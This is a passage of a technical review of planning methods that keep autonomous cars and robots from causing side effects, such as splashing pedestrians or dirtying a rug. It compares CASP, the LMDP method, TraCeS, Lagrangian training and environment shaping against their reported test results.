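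*TraCeS* lets the user set the minimum share d of trajectories that must be acceptable. Standard planners need a sum, so the method uses the negative logarithm of each of the estimator's factors as a step penalty and limits the expected total penalty to −ln d. By Jensen's inequality, a policy that meets this limit also meets the original one, to the extent that the estimator is correct, but the new limit can rule out some policies that the original would allow.

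The new limit can be much stricter than the user requires. With d = 0.9, the user would accept harm in 10 per cent of drives, and the allowed average cost is 0.105. If every harmful drive has a predicted acceptance probability of 0.10, each one has a cost of 2.30, so at most 4.6 per cent of drives can be harmful, even if all the others have zero cost. A more confident estimator makes the limit stricter still. The method caps the cost of a single step at 7, and if each harmful drive has one step at this cap, at most 1.5 per cent of drives can be harmful.

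### Plans that use up their allowance

When the designer can write the pattern as a formula, the planner can stop tracking it once the outcome is settled. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) maximises the probability of satisfying one temporal-logic formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another above a limit. A linear program finds the policy that the car follows until it satisfies one of the formulas. The car then switches to the best policy for the other.

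After its second fast crossing, the three-block plan similarly stops avoiding harm and optimises only the task. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) objects to such behaviour where a violation is catastrophic. Its example is a simulated delivery robot that must reach its target safely with a probability of at least 0.6 while using little energy. The standard method counts the energy used in all runs, including failed ones, so the robot sometimes gives up and stays near the start, which uses hardly any energy.

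Schmid and colleagues count only the energy used in successful runs, so the robot must remember whether it has failed and how much energy it has used. It tracks energy because, if only failed runs were excluded, the planner could lower the counted energy by making high-energy runs fail. The method may therefore also exclude high-energy successful runs. Successful deliveries used 19.7 units of energy on average, compared with 21.8 for the standard method.

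In the three-block example, all of the gain from tolerating harm in 10 per cent of drives comes from the harmful drives. The average saving in the harmless drives falls slightly, from 0.875 to 0.86. Schmid and colleagues accept such a trade when the violation is reversible, such as an office being at 26°C instead of 23°C, but not when an aircraft crashes. A passenger might count splashing pedestrians among the acceptable violations because it saves time, but the pedestrians get nothing in return.

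The method also applies to continuous positions if the space is divided into small cells. The error this adds to the probability of safety shrinks in proportion to the cell size, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With two position coordinates and the running total, the model had 562,500 states, and solving it took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of the multiplier. Reinforcement learning took 91 to 132 minutes and, in three of the four test environments, found safe routes that scored worse on the main objective. It remains an option for problems with too many dimensions for a grid.

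## How well do the two planning methods work in tests?

CASP avoided almost all harm in tests where the LMDP method caused harm nearly every time. But the methods differ in how they use slack and whether they track the drive's history, and the tests don't isolate the effect of either difference. The Lagrangian method of Low, Kumar and Sanner stayed within its limits in most training runs, but the tests of history-dependent harm didn't compare it with a method that planned for single-action harm.

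### CASP against the LMDP method

Srivastava and colleagues tested CASP on the driving grid and a box-pushing grid, each 15 by 15 cells. They set the limit on every kind of side effect to zero and allowed a slack of 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the task's best value. They simulated each policy 10,000 times.

Srivastava and colleagues compared CASP with a policy that optimised only the task and with two versions of the LMDP method. One version had a perfect model of single-action side effects, and the other had learned its model from a person's approvals and rejections. The LMDP method can't represent a history rule, so it planned with single-action penalties, and the researchers then judged the resulting runs by the history rule.

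The table shows the share of runs with any side effect, mild or severe.

| Test | Task-only policy | LMDP method, all slacks | CASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, single-action rule | 100% | 100% | 0.05% at every slack |
| Driving, history rule | 100% | 94–99% | 0% at every slack |
| Box-pushing, single-action rule | 97% | 97% | No plan at 15% slack, 0% at 20% and 25% |
| Box-pushing, history rule | 97% | 97–98% | No plan at 15% slack, 0% at 20% and 25% |

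In most of the LMDP results for driving under the history rule, the share of harmful drives is even closer to 100 per cent than it looks. One result is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.017. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so this result fits p = 0.9997, or three harmless drives in 10,000. The exception is the learned version with 25 per cent slack, where about 6 per cent of drives were harmless.

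CASP caused no harm in 10,000 drives, so its true rate of harm is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to the simulated grid, because the standard deviations measure variation between repeated runs of one plan, not between street layouts. Under the single-action rule, about five drives in 10,000 caused harm despite the limit of zero, possibly because the learned controller was imperfect.

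### Did CASP need its memory?

The LMDP method did as badly under the single-action rule as under the history rule, so dependence on history can't explain its failure. Its limit on the loss in each state is enough to explain the driving results. With 25 per cent slack on a drive of 28 moves, that limit is only 0.061, far below the loss of 1 from slowing down once.

A planner without memory could have passed the history test for driving. The single-action rule counts every fast puddle crossing as a side effect, and a drive without one can't have mild or severe side effects under the history rule. CASP's plan for the single-action test crossed a puddle fast in only about five of 10,000 drives. If both tests used the same grid, that plan would have been harmless under the history rule in at least 99.9 per cent of drives.

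The history rule benefits the car only by letting it drive fast through some puddles when nobody is near. This would lower the travel cost, but the results tables don't include that figure, so it is unclear whether the car ever drove through puddles fast under CASP.

Like the task-only policy, CASP and the LMDP method produced no mild drives, so the 25 per cent limit had no visible effect on their results either.

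With both limits at zero, the exact share of dirty rug doesn't matter in box-pushing, even though box-pushing looks like the better test of history dependence. On a rug of up to 100 cells, one dirty cell covers at least 1 per cent of the area, which is enough to count as mild. The robot must therefore keep the whole rug clean, just as it must under the single-action rule, and CASP's results are the same under both rules.

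The way Srivastava and colleagues count harm also does not show partial success. A planner that cut splashes from ten per drive to one would still score 100 per cent for harm under the single-action rule. If the LMDP method also planned with equal single-action penalties in the history test, its penalties gave no extra weight to puddles near pedestrians, although the history rule treats those crossings as the worst.

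### Odd results in box-pushing

One row of the box-pushing table doesn't fit the others. With a perfect model and 15 per cent slack, 95 per cent of the LMDP method's runs have mild side effects and 2 per cent have severe ones. In the method's other rows, and for the task-only policy, 2 to 3 per cent of runs have mild side effects and 94 to 95 per cent have severe ones.

If the row is correct, the method made nearly all the harm mild with the smallest slack but not with more slack. That is implausible, because extra slack only adds policies to choose from. The two numbers were probably swapped, although Srivastava's thesis repeats the row unchanged. Either way, the robot dirtied the rug in about 97 per cent of runs.

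Wrapping the box costs 5, which may be why CASP fails at 15 per cent slack. If wrapping is the lowest-cost way to keep the rug clean, and 20 per cent slack is enough but 15 per cent isn't, the task itself must cost between about 25 and 33.

Srivastava also tested CASP with 15 per cent slack and looser limits, such as allowing mild side effects in up to 10 per cent of runs and severe ones in up to 10 per cent. According to the 2023 paper, the eight-node box-pushing controller avoided all side effects in these tests. This is hard to reconcile with CASP's failure to find a plan at the same slack when the limit was zero, since a plan with no side effects would have met that limit too.

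The stricter program may have rejected a harmless plan because the controller raised false alarms. However, the four-node controller for the single-action rule also found no plan at 15 per cent, which suggests that the slack was too small. The thesis makes a more cautious claim than the paper, stating only that eight nodes performed best overall.

The driving tests give clearer evidence of false alarms. With limits of 10 per cent for severe harm and 10 or 20 per cent for mild harm, the five-node controller found no plan. The seven-node controller had found a harmless plan within the same slack with limits of zero, so the five-node controller must have predicted harm for harmless drives.

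Small controllers caused the opposite problem in box-pushing. The four-node controller did poorly with the loosest limits, and the six-node controller did poorly with two of the three sets of limits. Using CASP with a weak controller may thus produce either no plan or a harmful one.

### The Lagrangian method on the grids

*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* also includes a driving test, but its side effects are Markovian. The car causes harm if it drives fast near a pedestrian or a puddle. Low, Kumar and Sanner compared their model-based and model-free methods with the 2022 version of the LMDP method on five driving instances and five box-pushing instances. All the side effects were avoidable.

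The table gives the average reward and side-effect penalty, with the standard deviation of the penalty. A mild side effect adds 5 to the penalty and a severe one adds 10. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Method | Driving: reward | Driving: penalty | Box-pushing: reward | Box-pushing: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDP method | −26.59 | 8.24 ± 8.75 | −30.43 | 0.76 ± 3.40 |
| Model-free gradient | −28.10 | 5.10 ± 7.46 | −28.29 | 59.00 ± 10.95 |
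| Model-based gradient | −25.78 | 2.97 ± 6.61 | −26.80 | 0.30 ± 0.72 |

The model-based method has the best average in every column, but the driving penalties vary so much that the ranking is uncertain. A penalty can't be negative, so a standard deviation more than twice the average means a few cases account for most of the harm. For example, four harmless instances and a fifth with a penalty of about 15 would give almost the same average and spread as the model-based result. If each method had only five independent results, the model-based method's advantage of 5.27 over the LMDP method would be about one standard error.

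The model-free method fails much more clearly in box-pushing, where a penalty of 59 means at least six harmful steps in an average run. Low, Kumar and Sanner attribute this to over-correction, since the robot causes harm only while pushing the box.

In one training run of the model-based method, reward and harm were both low for the first 200 rounds because the robot hadn't discovered that it could pick up the box. Harm rose once the robot learned to push the box to the goal, and this raised the Lagrange multiplier. After about 500 rounds, the robot began to improve its reward and reduce harm together.

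The LMDP method also did far better at box-pushing here than in Srivastava and colleagues' tests. Each side effect adds a penalty of at least 5, so the method's average penalty of 0.76 means that at most 15 per cent of runs had one, compared with 97 per cent in Srivastava and colleagues' tests. Differences between the two versions of the task probably explain much of the gap. Low, Kumar and Sanner describe a robot that must keep the box off certain surfaces and don't mention a wrapping action. In that version, the robot can avoid harm by taking another route, which uses no slack if it is equally short.

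Low, Kumar and Sanner say the model-based method met the limits better than the other two in grid tests with history-dependent side effects, and they refer readers to their supplement for those tests. The supplement in the preprint contains training settings, one training run for the heating task, and details of the hardware and code, but no results for the grid tests with history-dependent side effects.

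### The dirty zone and the server room

The main text includes two history-dependent tests. The total number of time steps matters in the navigation task with the dirty zone, while only consecutive steps matter in the heating task with the server room. The target in both was for at least 95 per cent of runs to be harmless.

Low, Kumar and Sanner trained each method five times and evaluated it at regular intervals on 100 separate test runs. They also used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, to train a policy that optimised only the task.

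In navigation, the task-only policy caused side effects in almost every run. The model-based method almost always met the target over the last 200 training rounds, with an average reward of about −95. The model-free method never met it and earned less reward.

In the heating task, the task-only policy always violated the limit. Most, but not all, of the model-based training runs led to a safe policy. The model-free method did not reach a solution in any training run, so Low, Kumar and Sanner left it out of the reported results.

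These results show that the model-based method can learn from labels that depend on a whole run, but not that it needs to keep a count during the run. In the navigation training run that the paper describes, the agent found a path around the dirty zone. A penalty on every step inside the zone would encourage the same path. In the heating task, a planner could similarly try to keep the server room below 21°C all the time. Neither test included a planner with such a single-step penalty, so the tests don't measure the benefit of a history-dependent classifier.

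### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would apply the same slack rule to every planner. One way is to run CASP's linear program three times with the same total slack: without memory, with the learned controller and with a handwritten counter. Comparing the run without memory to the one with the handwritten counter would show how much memory helps, and comparing the two runs with memory would show how much is lost by learning the pattern from data.

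The test also needs a side effect that can be detected only by counting, and too little slack to avoid every step that contributes to it. Suppose a road has ten blocks, each with a puddle half the time, and the car sees a puddle only when it reaches the block. The passenger accepts up to three fast puddle crossings per drive, and each slow crossing adds 1 to the cost. The state records only the current block and whether it has a puddle. The table shows the average extra cost of three plans that never make more than three fast crossings.

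| Plan | Average extra cost |
|---|---|
| Cross every puddle slowly | 5.0 |
| Choose three blocks in advance and cross puddles fast only there | 3.5 |
| Count, and cross the first three puddles fast | 2.1 |

With a slack of 2.5, only a planner that keeps count can satisfy the passenger and stay within the slack. This is true only if the puddles are unpredictable. On a road with ten known puddles, a planner without memory could choose three in advance and do just as well.

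People would have to supply the labels, including inconsistent ones. Srivastava and colleagues leave noisy training data to future work, but noise could be a serious problem for CASP. If one in ten harmless drives gets a harmful label at random, a controller that fits the labels well will assign about a 10 per cent probability of harm to every harmless drive. No plan could then meet a limit of zero, even if it caused no harm. Other passengers should judge the final drives, so that the test measures their reactions and not just how well the planner satisfies its own controller.

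The last requirement is realistic driving, with continuous speeds, other traffic and several routes. Motion sickness would be a suitable side effect because it builds up over a trip and passengers can report it. The results should include travel cost, the number of harmful drives and the amount of harm in each, since a low rate of harmful drives could mean the car was too cautious.

### The closest test so far

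Among the methods from 2025 and 2026, *TraCeS* comes closest to such a test. Its hidden rule limits accumulated cost to 25, so a violation can't be identified from a single step. Unlike the 2023 Lagrangian method, it also gives the policy the estimator's memory as an input.

The comparison also includes a method without memory, which estimates a cost for each step and a threshold for the total. It exceeded the limit in five of the eight main tasks, while *TraCeS* stayed below it in all eight. But this isn't clear evidence that memory helps, because the true cost in these tasks was a sum of step costs, which the simpler method could represent. *TraCeS* suggests another reason for the simpler method's erratic results. Many combinations of costs and threshold fit the same labels, since adding the same amount to the total cost and the threshold doesn't change the prediction.

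Even a standard planner given the true costs and the limit exceeded the limit in three of the eight tasks, so some of the violations with the learned cost may come from the planner rather than the learned cost itself.

The main results also give the average cost instead of the share of runs that stayed within the limit. For a simulated walking robot, the average was 24.1, so close to the limit of 25 that many individual runs may have exceeded it. Each of those runs would count as a violation under the rule that produced the labels.

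*TraCeS* reports that its method still worked when some labels were wrong, but its main noise tests added errors to labels from a simulator. The 12 tasks use simulated robots that run, walk or circle an area. Some are called cars, but the tasks include no passengers, traffic or puddles.

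## Can changing the environment prevent these side effects instead?

A car makes a splash only when it drives fast through a puddle, so a city could prevent the splash by draining the street instead of changing how the car drives. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. A person makes small changes to the surroundings so that the system causes less harm while doing its task, without the system learning about the harm. An earlier paper on the idea, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), points out that feedback from people is often expensive, and that how fast a system learns from it depends on what information its state includes.

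Companies already adapt environments to their machines. Amazon, for example, rearranged its warehouses for its robots and covered skylights to reduce glare. Those changes helped the robots do their task, whereas environment shaping is meant to reduce the harm they cause while doing it.

### How the car and the road engineer take turns

The car plans as before and knows nothing about side effects. The other party is a person who can recognise the harm and change the surroundings, such as a road engineer. The two share a map, and the engineer has a finite list of possible changes, each with a cost. They then take turns:

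1. The car finds the best policy for its task and gives the engineer some sample drives.
2. The engineer works out the policy from these drives and estimates its penalty. If the penalty is within a tolerance set in advance, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the engineer picks the change with the highest net gain. If no change is better than leaving the road alone, the process ends.
4. The engineer tries the change on the map, and the car plans again. If the car can no longer complete its task within its slack, the engineer rejects the change. Otherwise, the engineer estimates the penalty again from new sample drives.

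At the end, the engineer keeps the version of the road with the lowest estimated penalty. The net gain of a change ω is

U(ω) = R_N(π, E) − R_N(π, E_ω) − C(ω)

π is the car's current policy, E is the current road and E_ω is the road after the change. R_N is the penalty for the whole policy, and C is the cost of the change, in the same units as R_N. The engineer can spread this cost over many drives.

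Suppose the car's route has 40 fast moves and crosses two shallow potholes and one deep one. A fast crossing has a penalty of 2 for a shallow pothole and 5 for a deep one, so the total penalty is 9. All three potholes are in one zone, which contains 12 of the 40 moves. Lowering the speed limit costs 0.5 per pothole and filling the potholes costs 2 each, spread over ten drives.

| Change | Cost per drive | Penalty removed | Net gain |
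|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit in the zone | 0.15 | 9 | 8.85 |
| Fill all three potholes | 0.60 | 9 | 8.40 |
| Fill only the deep pothole | 0.20 | 5 | 4.80 |

The engineer tries the speed limit first. A slow move has a cost of 2 instead of 1, which raises the cost of the drive from 40 to 52. A slack of 25 per cent allows at most 50. If every route around the zone also exceeds 50, the engineer rejects the speed limit and tries filling all three potholes.

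The formula assumes that the car keeps its current policy, but a lower speed limit might make it take another street with more potholes. The engineer finds this out in step 4, before anyone changes the real road. The final road therefore never has a higher estimated penalty than the original, and the car can still do its task within the slack. But the penalty may stay above the tolerance if no change on the list removes enough harm, or if the changes that do are too expensive.

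### Judging the policy as a whole

Because R_N applies to the whole policy, shaping can also deal with side effects that depend on history. Suppose a car drives fast through four puddles on a street, each with a pedestrian beside it. The passenger objects to three or more splashes, so the drive has a penalty of 10. Draining a puddle costs 2 per drive.

Draining one puddle removes no penalty, because three splashes remain. Draining two removes all of it, for a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6, while draining all four has a net gain of 2. The engineer therefore drains two. Nobody has to decide how much of the penalty belongs to each splash, and the car doesn't need to count splashes. It drives fast through the two remaining puddles every time, and the passenger accepts two splashes.

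The threshold still complicates the engineer's work. The algorithm applies each change separately to the original road, so it can't drain one puddle and then drain another. If the list contains only single puddles, draining each one has a net gain of −2, so the engineer changes nothing. The list has to include combinations, and a street with ten puddles has 1,023 of them. The engineer may need only a few if the puddles are interchangeable, but somebody has to know which ones to list.

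A change to the road also can't adjust to what has already happened on a drive. On the earlier ten-block road with unpredictable puddles, the city would have to drain seven blocks to guarantee that a car that always drives fast makes at most three fast crossings. A car that counts its fast crossings can stay within that limit without any drainage work.

Shaping the environment is more useful when the side effect depends on the combined history of a fleet. A barrier across a street stops every car, so the cars don't have to share a count of their visits. But an ordinary barrier can't enforce a limit of ten cars a day.

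### The pothole experiment

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested shaping on a driving grid of 25 by 15 cells with potholes instead of puddles. The car's state included only its location. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gave the passenger a bumpy ride and had a penalty of 2. Driving fast through a deep one could also damage the car and had a penalty of 5. The costs of fast and slow moves were the same as in the example above.

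Six of the twelve changes on the list lowered the speed limit in one of four zones, in the zones with shallow potholes, or everywhere. The other six filled all potholes, all deep ones, or the deep ones in one of the four zones. As in the example, lowering the limit cost 0.5 per pothole and filling cost 2 per pothole.

The car's slack was 25 per cent, and the engineer's tolerance was zero. When the engineer could test every change, shaping removed all side effects after ten observed routes. When the engineer could test only four, observing more routes reduced the harm but never eliminated it.

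At this slack, lowering the speed limit everywhere could never work, because it doubles the cost of every drive. The algorithm may also have removed useful changes when it shortened the list. When two changes lead to similar roads, it drops the one with the higher cost, regardless of where the car drives. Filling a pothole has four times the cost of lowering the speed limit for it, so the algorithm would drop the filling whenever it classed the two results as similar.

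A limited budget worked better in box-pushing, where the list had 24 changes, such as moving a vase or putting a protective sheet over the rug. With a budget of three, shaping did about as well as with the full list and tested half as many changes. It needed at most five observed runs to remove the avoidable side effects, with no slack for the robot. Shaping can also remove harm that no policy could avoid. If a rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't go around it, but a person can put a sheet over it.

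In a separate driving test, Saisubramanian and colleagues varied both the car's slack and the engineer's tolerance between 0 and 25 per cent. Increasing the car's slack reduced harm the most.

They also compared shaping with a car that learned from a person's approval or rejection of its moves. That car failed to avoid the potholes, which they attribute to its limited state. The engineer knew where the potholes were, so the comparison shows the value of that knowledge as well as of changing the road.

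None of these tests includes a side effect that depends on history. Each penalty in the driving test is for a single action, such as one fast move through a pothole, and the same is true of dirtying the rug or knocking over the vase. The frequent splashing in Srivastava and colleagues' example would have tested the claim about histories, as would a passenger who minds only the third bump. The claim follows from the definition of R_N, but no experiment has shown how well a person can estimate a history-dependent penalty from ten drives.

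### Changes that leave the policy as it was

Filling a pothole and lowering the speed limit can prevent the same bump, but only lowering the speed limit affects the car's policy. Saisubramanian and colleagues call a change *policy-preserving* if it leaves the car's original policy the same. They prove that a change is policy-preserving if it alters only features that don't affect the policy.

The car in the experiment plans using its location and the costs of its moves, so filling a pothole doesn't change its plan or require any slack. The sample drives the engineer has already seen also remain valid. Lowering the speed limit, however, removes an action, so the car has to plan again, may need some slack and may choose a different street.

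An engineer may not know in advance whether a change to the environment will preserve the car's policy, because that depends on the car's model. Waymo's cars automatically track the potholes they encounter, according to KTVU's *Waymo & Waze to collect pothole data in Bay Area*. If a car also uses this information to choose its route, it could return to a street it had been avoiding after a pothole there is filled.

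A policy-preserving change may also stop working when the car's policy changes for another reason. If the engineer fills only the potholes on the car's current route, a software update could send the car down a street that still has potholes. Filling every pothole avoids this problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues call a change *robust* if the harm stays within the tolerance for every policy the slack allows.

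### Control of the road

According to studies that Saisubramanian and colleagues cite, users are generally willing to make minor changes to their surroundings. But while a robot's owner can move a rug, neither a car's passengers nor the people who live on the street can fill a pothole or change a speed limit.

An Atlanta resident put a children-at-play sign in the road to keep empty Waymo cars out of a cul-de-sac. The sign stopped them from entering, but at one point eight cars were stuck trying to turn round, WSB-TV reported in *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*. Unlike the algorithm in step 4, the resident had no way to see how the cars would react before making the change.

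Straight Arrow's *Empty Waymo self-driving cars are going in circles in these Atlanta cul-de-sacs* adds that the neighbours had already contacted the company, a city council member and the state transport department without getting any action. Waymo said it had since addressed the routing, which is a change to the cars rather than the street.

In a 2026 pilot programme, Waymo's cars detect potholes and share the data through the navigation app Waze with city transport departments, which own the roads. The cars had flagged about 500 potholes in five areas when the programme was announced, according to FOX LA's *Waymo partners with Waze to help LA detect, fix potholes using AI*. The data should help crews decide which repairs to do first. Aldis (2026), in *Waymo helps City of Austin detect potholes*, reports that crews in Austin are using the cars to identify road problems.

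This is still only part of environment shaping. The engineer in the algorithm sees the car's routes and estimates the harm of its whole policy. A list of potholes doesn't show whether cars hit them fast, slow down for them or steer around them. It also doesn't help with puddles, because a splash harms the pedestrian and may not show up in the car's data.

### Sample drives and other road users

A few sample drives can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose the car takes a side street full of potholes on 5 per cent of its drives. The chance that ten sample drives all miss that street is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 100 sample drives, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent, but someone has to review them all and repeat the review after each change that alters the policy.

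The method also assumes that the car repeats the same task. This may suit a shuttle with a fixed route, but a robotaxi goes somewhere different with almost every passenger. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that extending the algorithm to several tasks is not straightforward, because the engineer would need to know how the system behaves in each task and estimate a separate slack for it.

They also acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't account for interference with other users of the same space. In the example with three potholes, the lower speed limit adds 12 to the cost of a drive through the zone. If it adds the same amount for 100 other drivers every day, their total added cost is 1,200 a day. The net gain leaves this out unless the engineer includes it in the cost of the change. Filling the potholes doesn't slow anyone down once the work is finished, so it may be the better choice for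 the city even when the speed limit has the higher net gain.

Some changes to a road create new side effects. According to Waymo, its cars kept turning around on 15th Avenue because of San Francisco's "Slow Streets" signs.

Repairs can cause problems while they are under way. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo had to stop driving on the state's freeways in November 2026 after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". An imminent hazard is much more serious than the bumps and splashes that shaping is meant to prevent, but filling potholes may also require a work zone.
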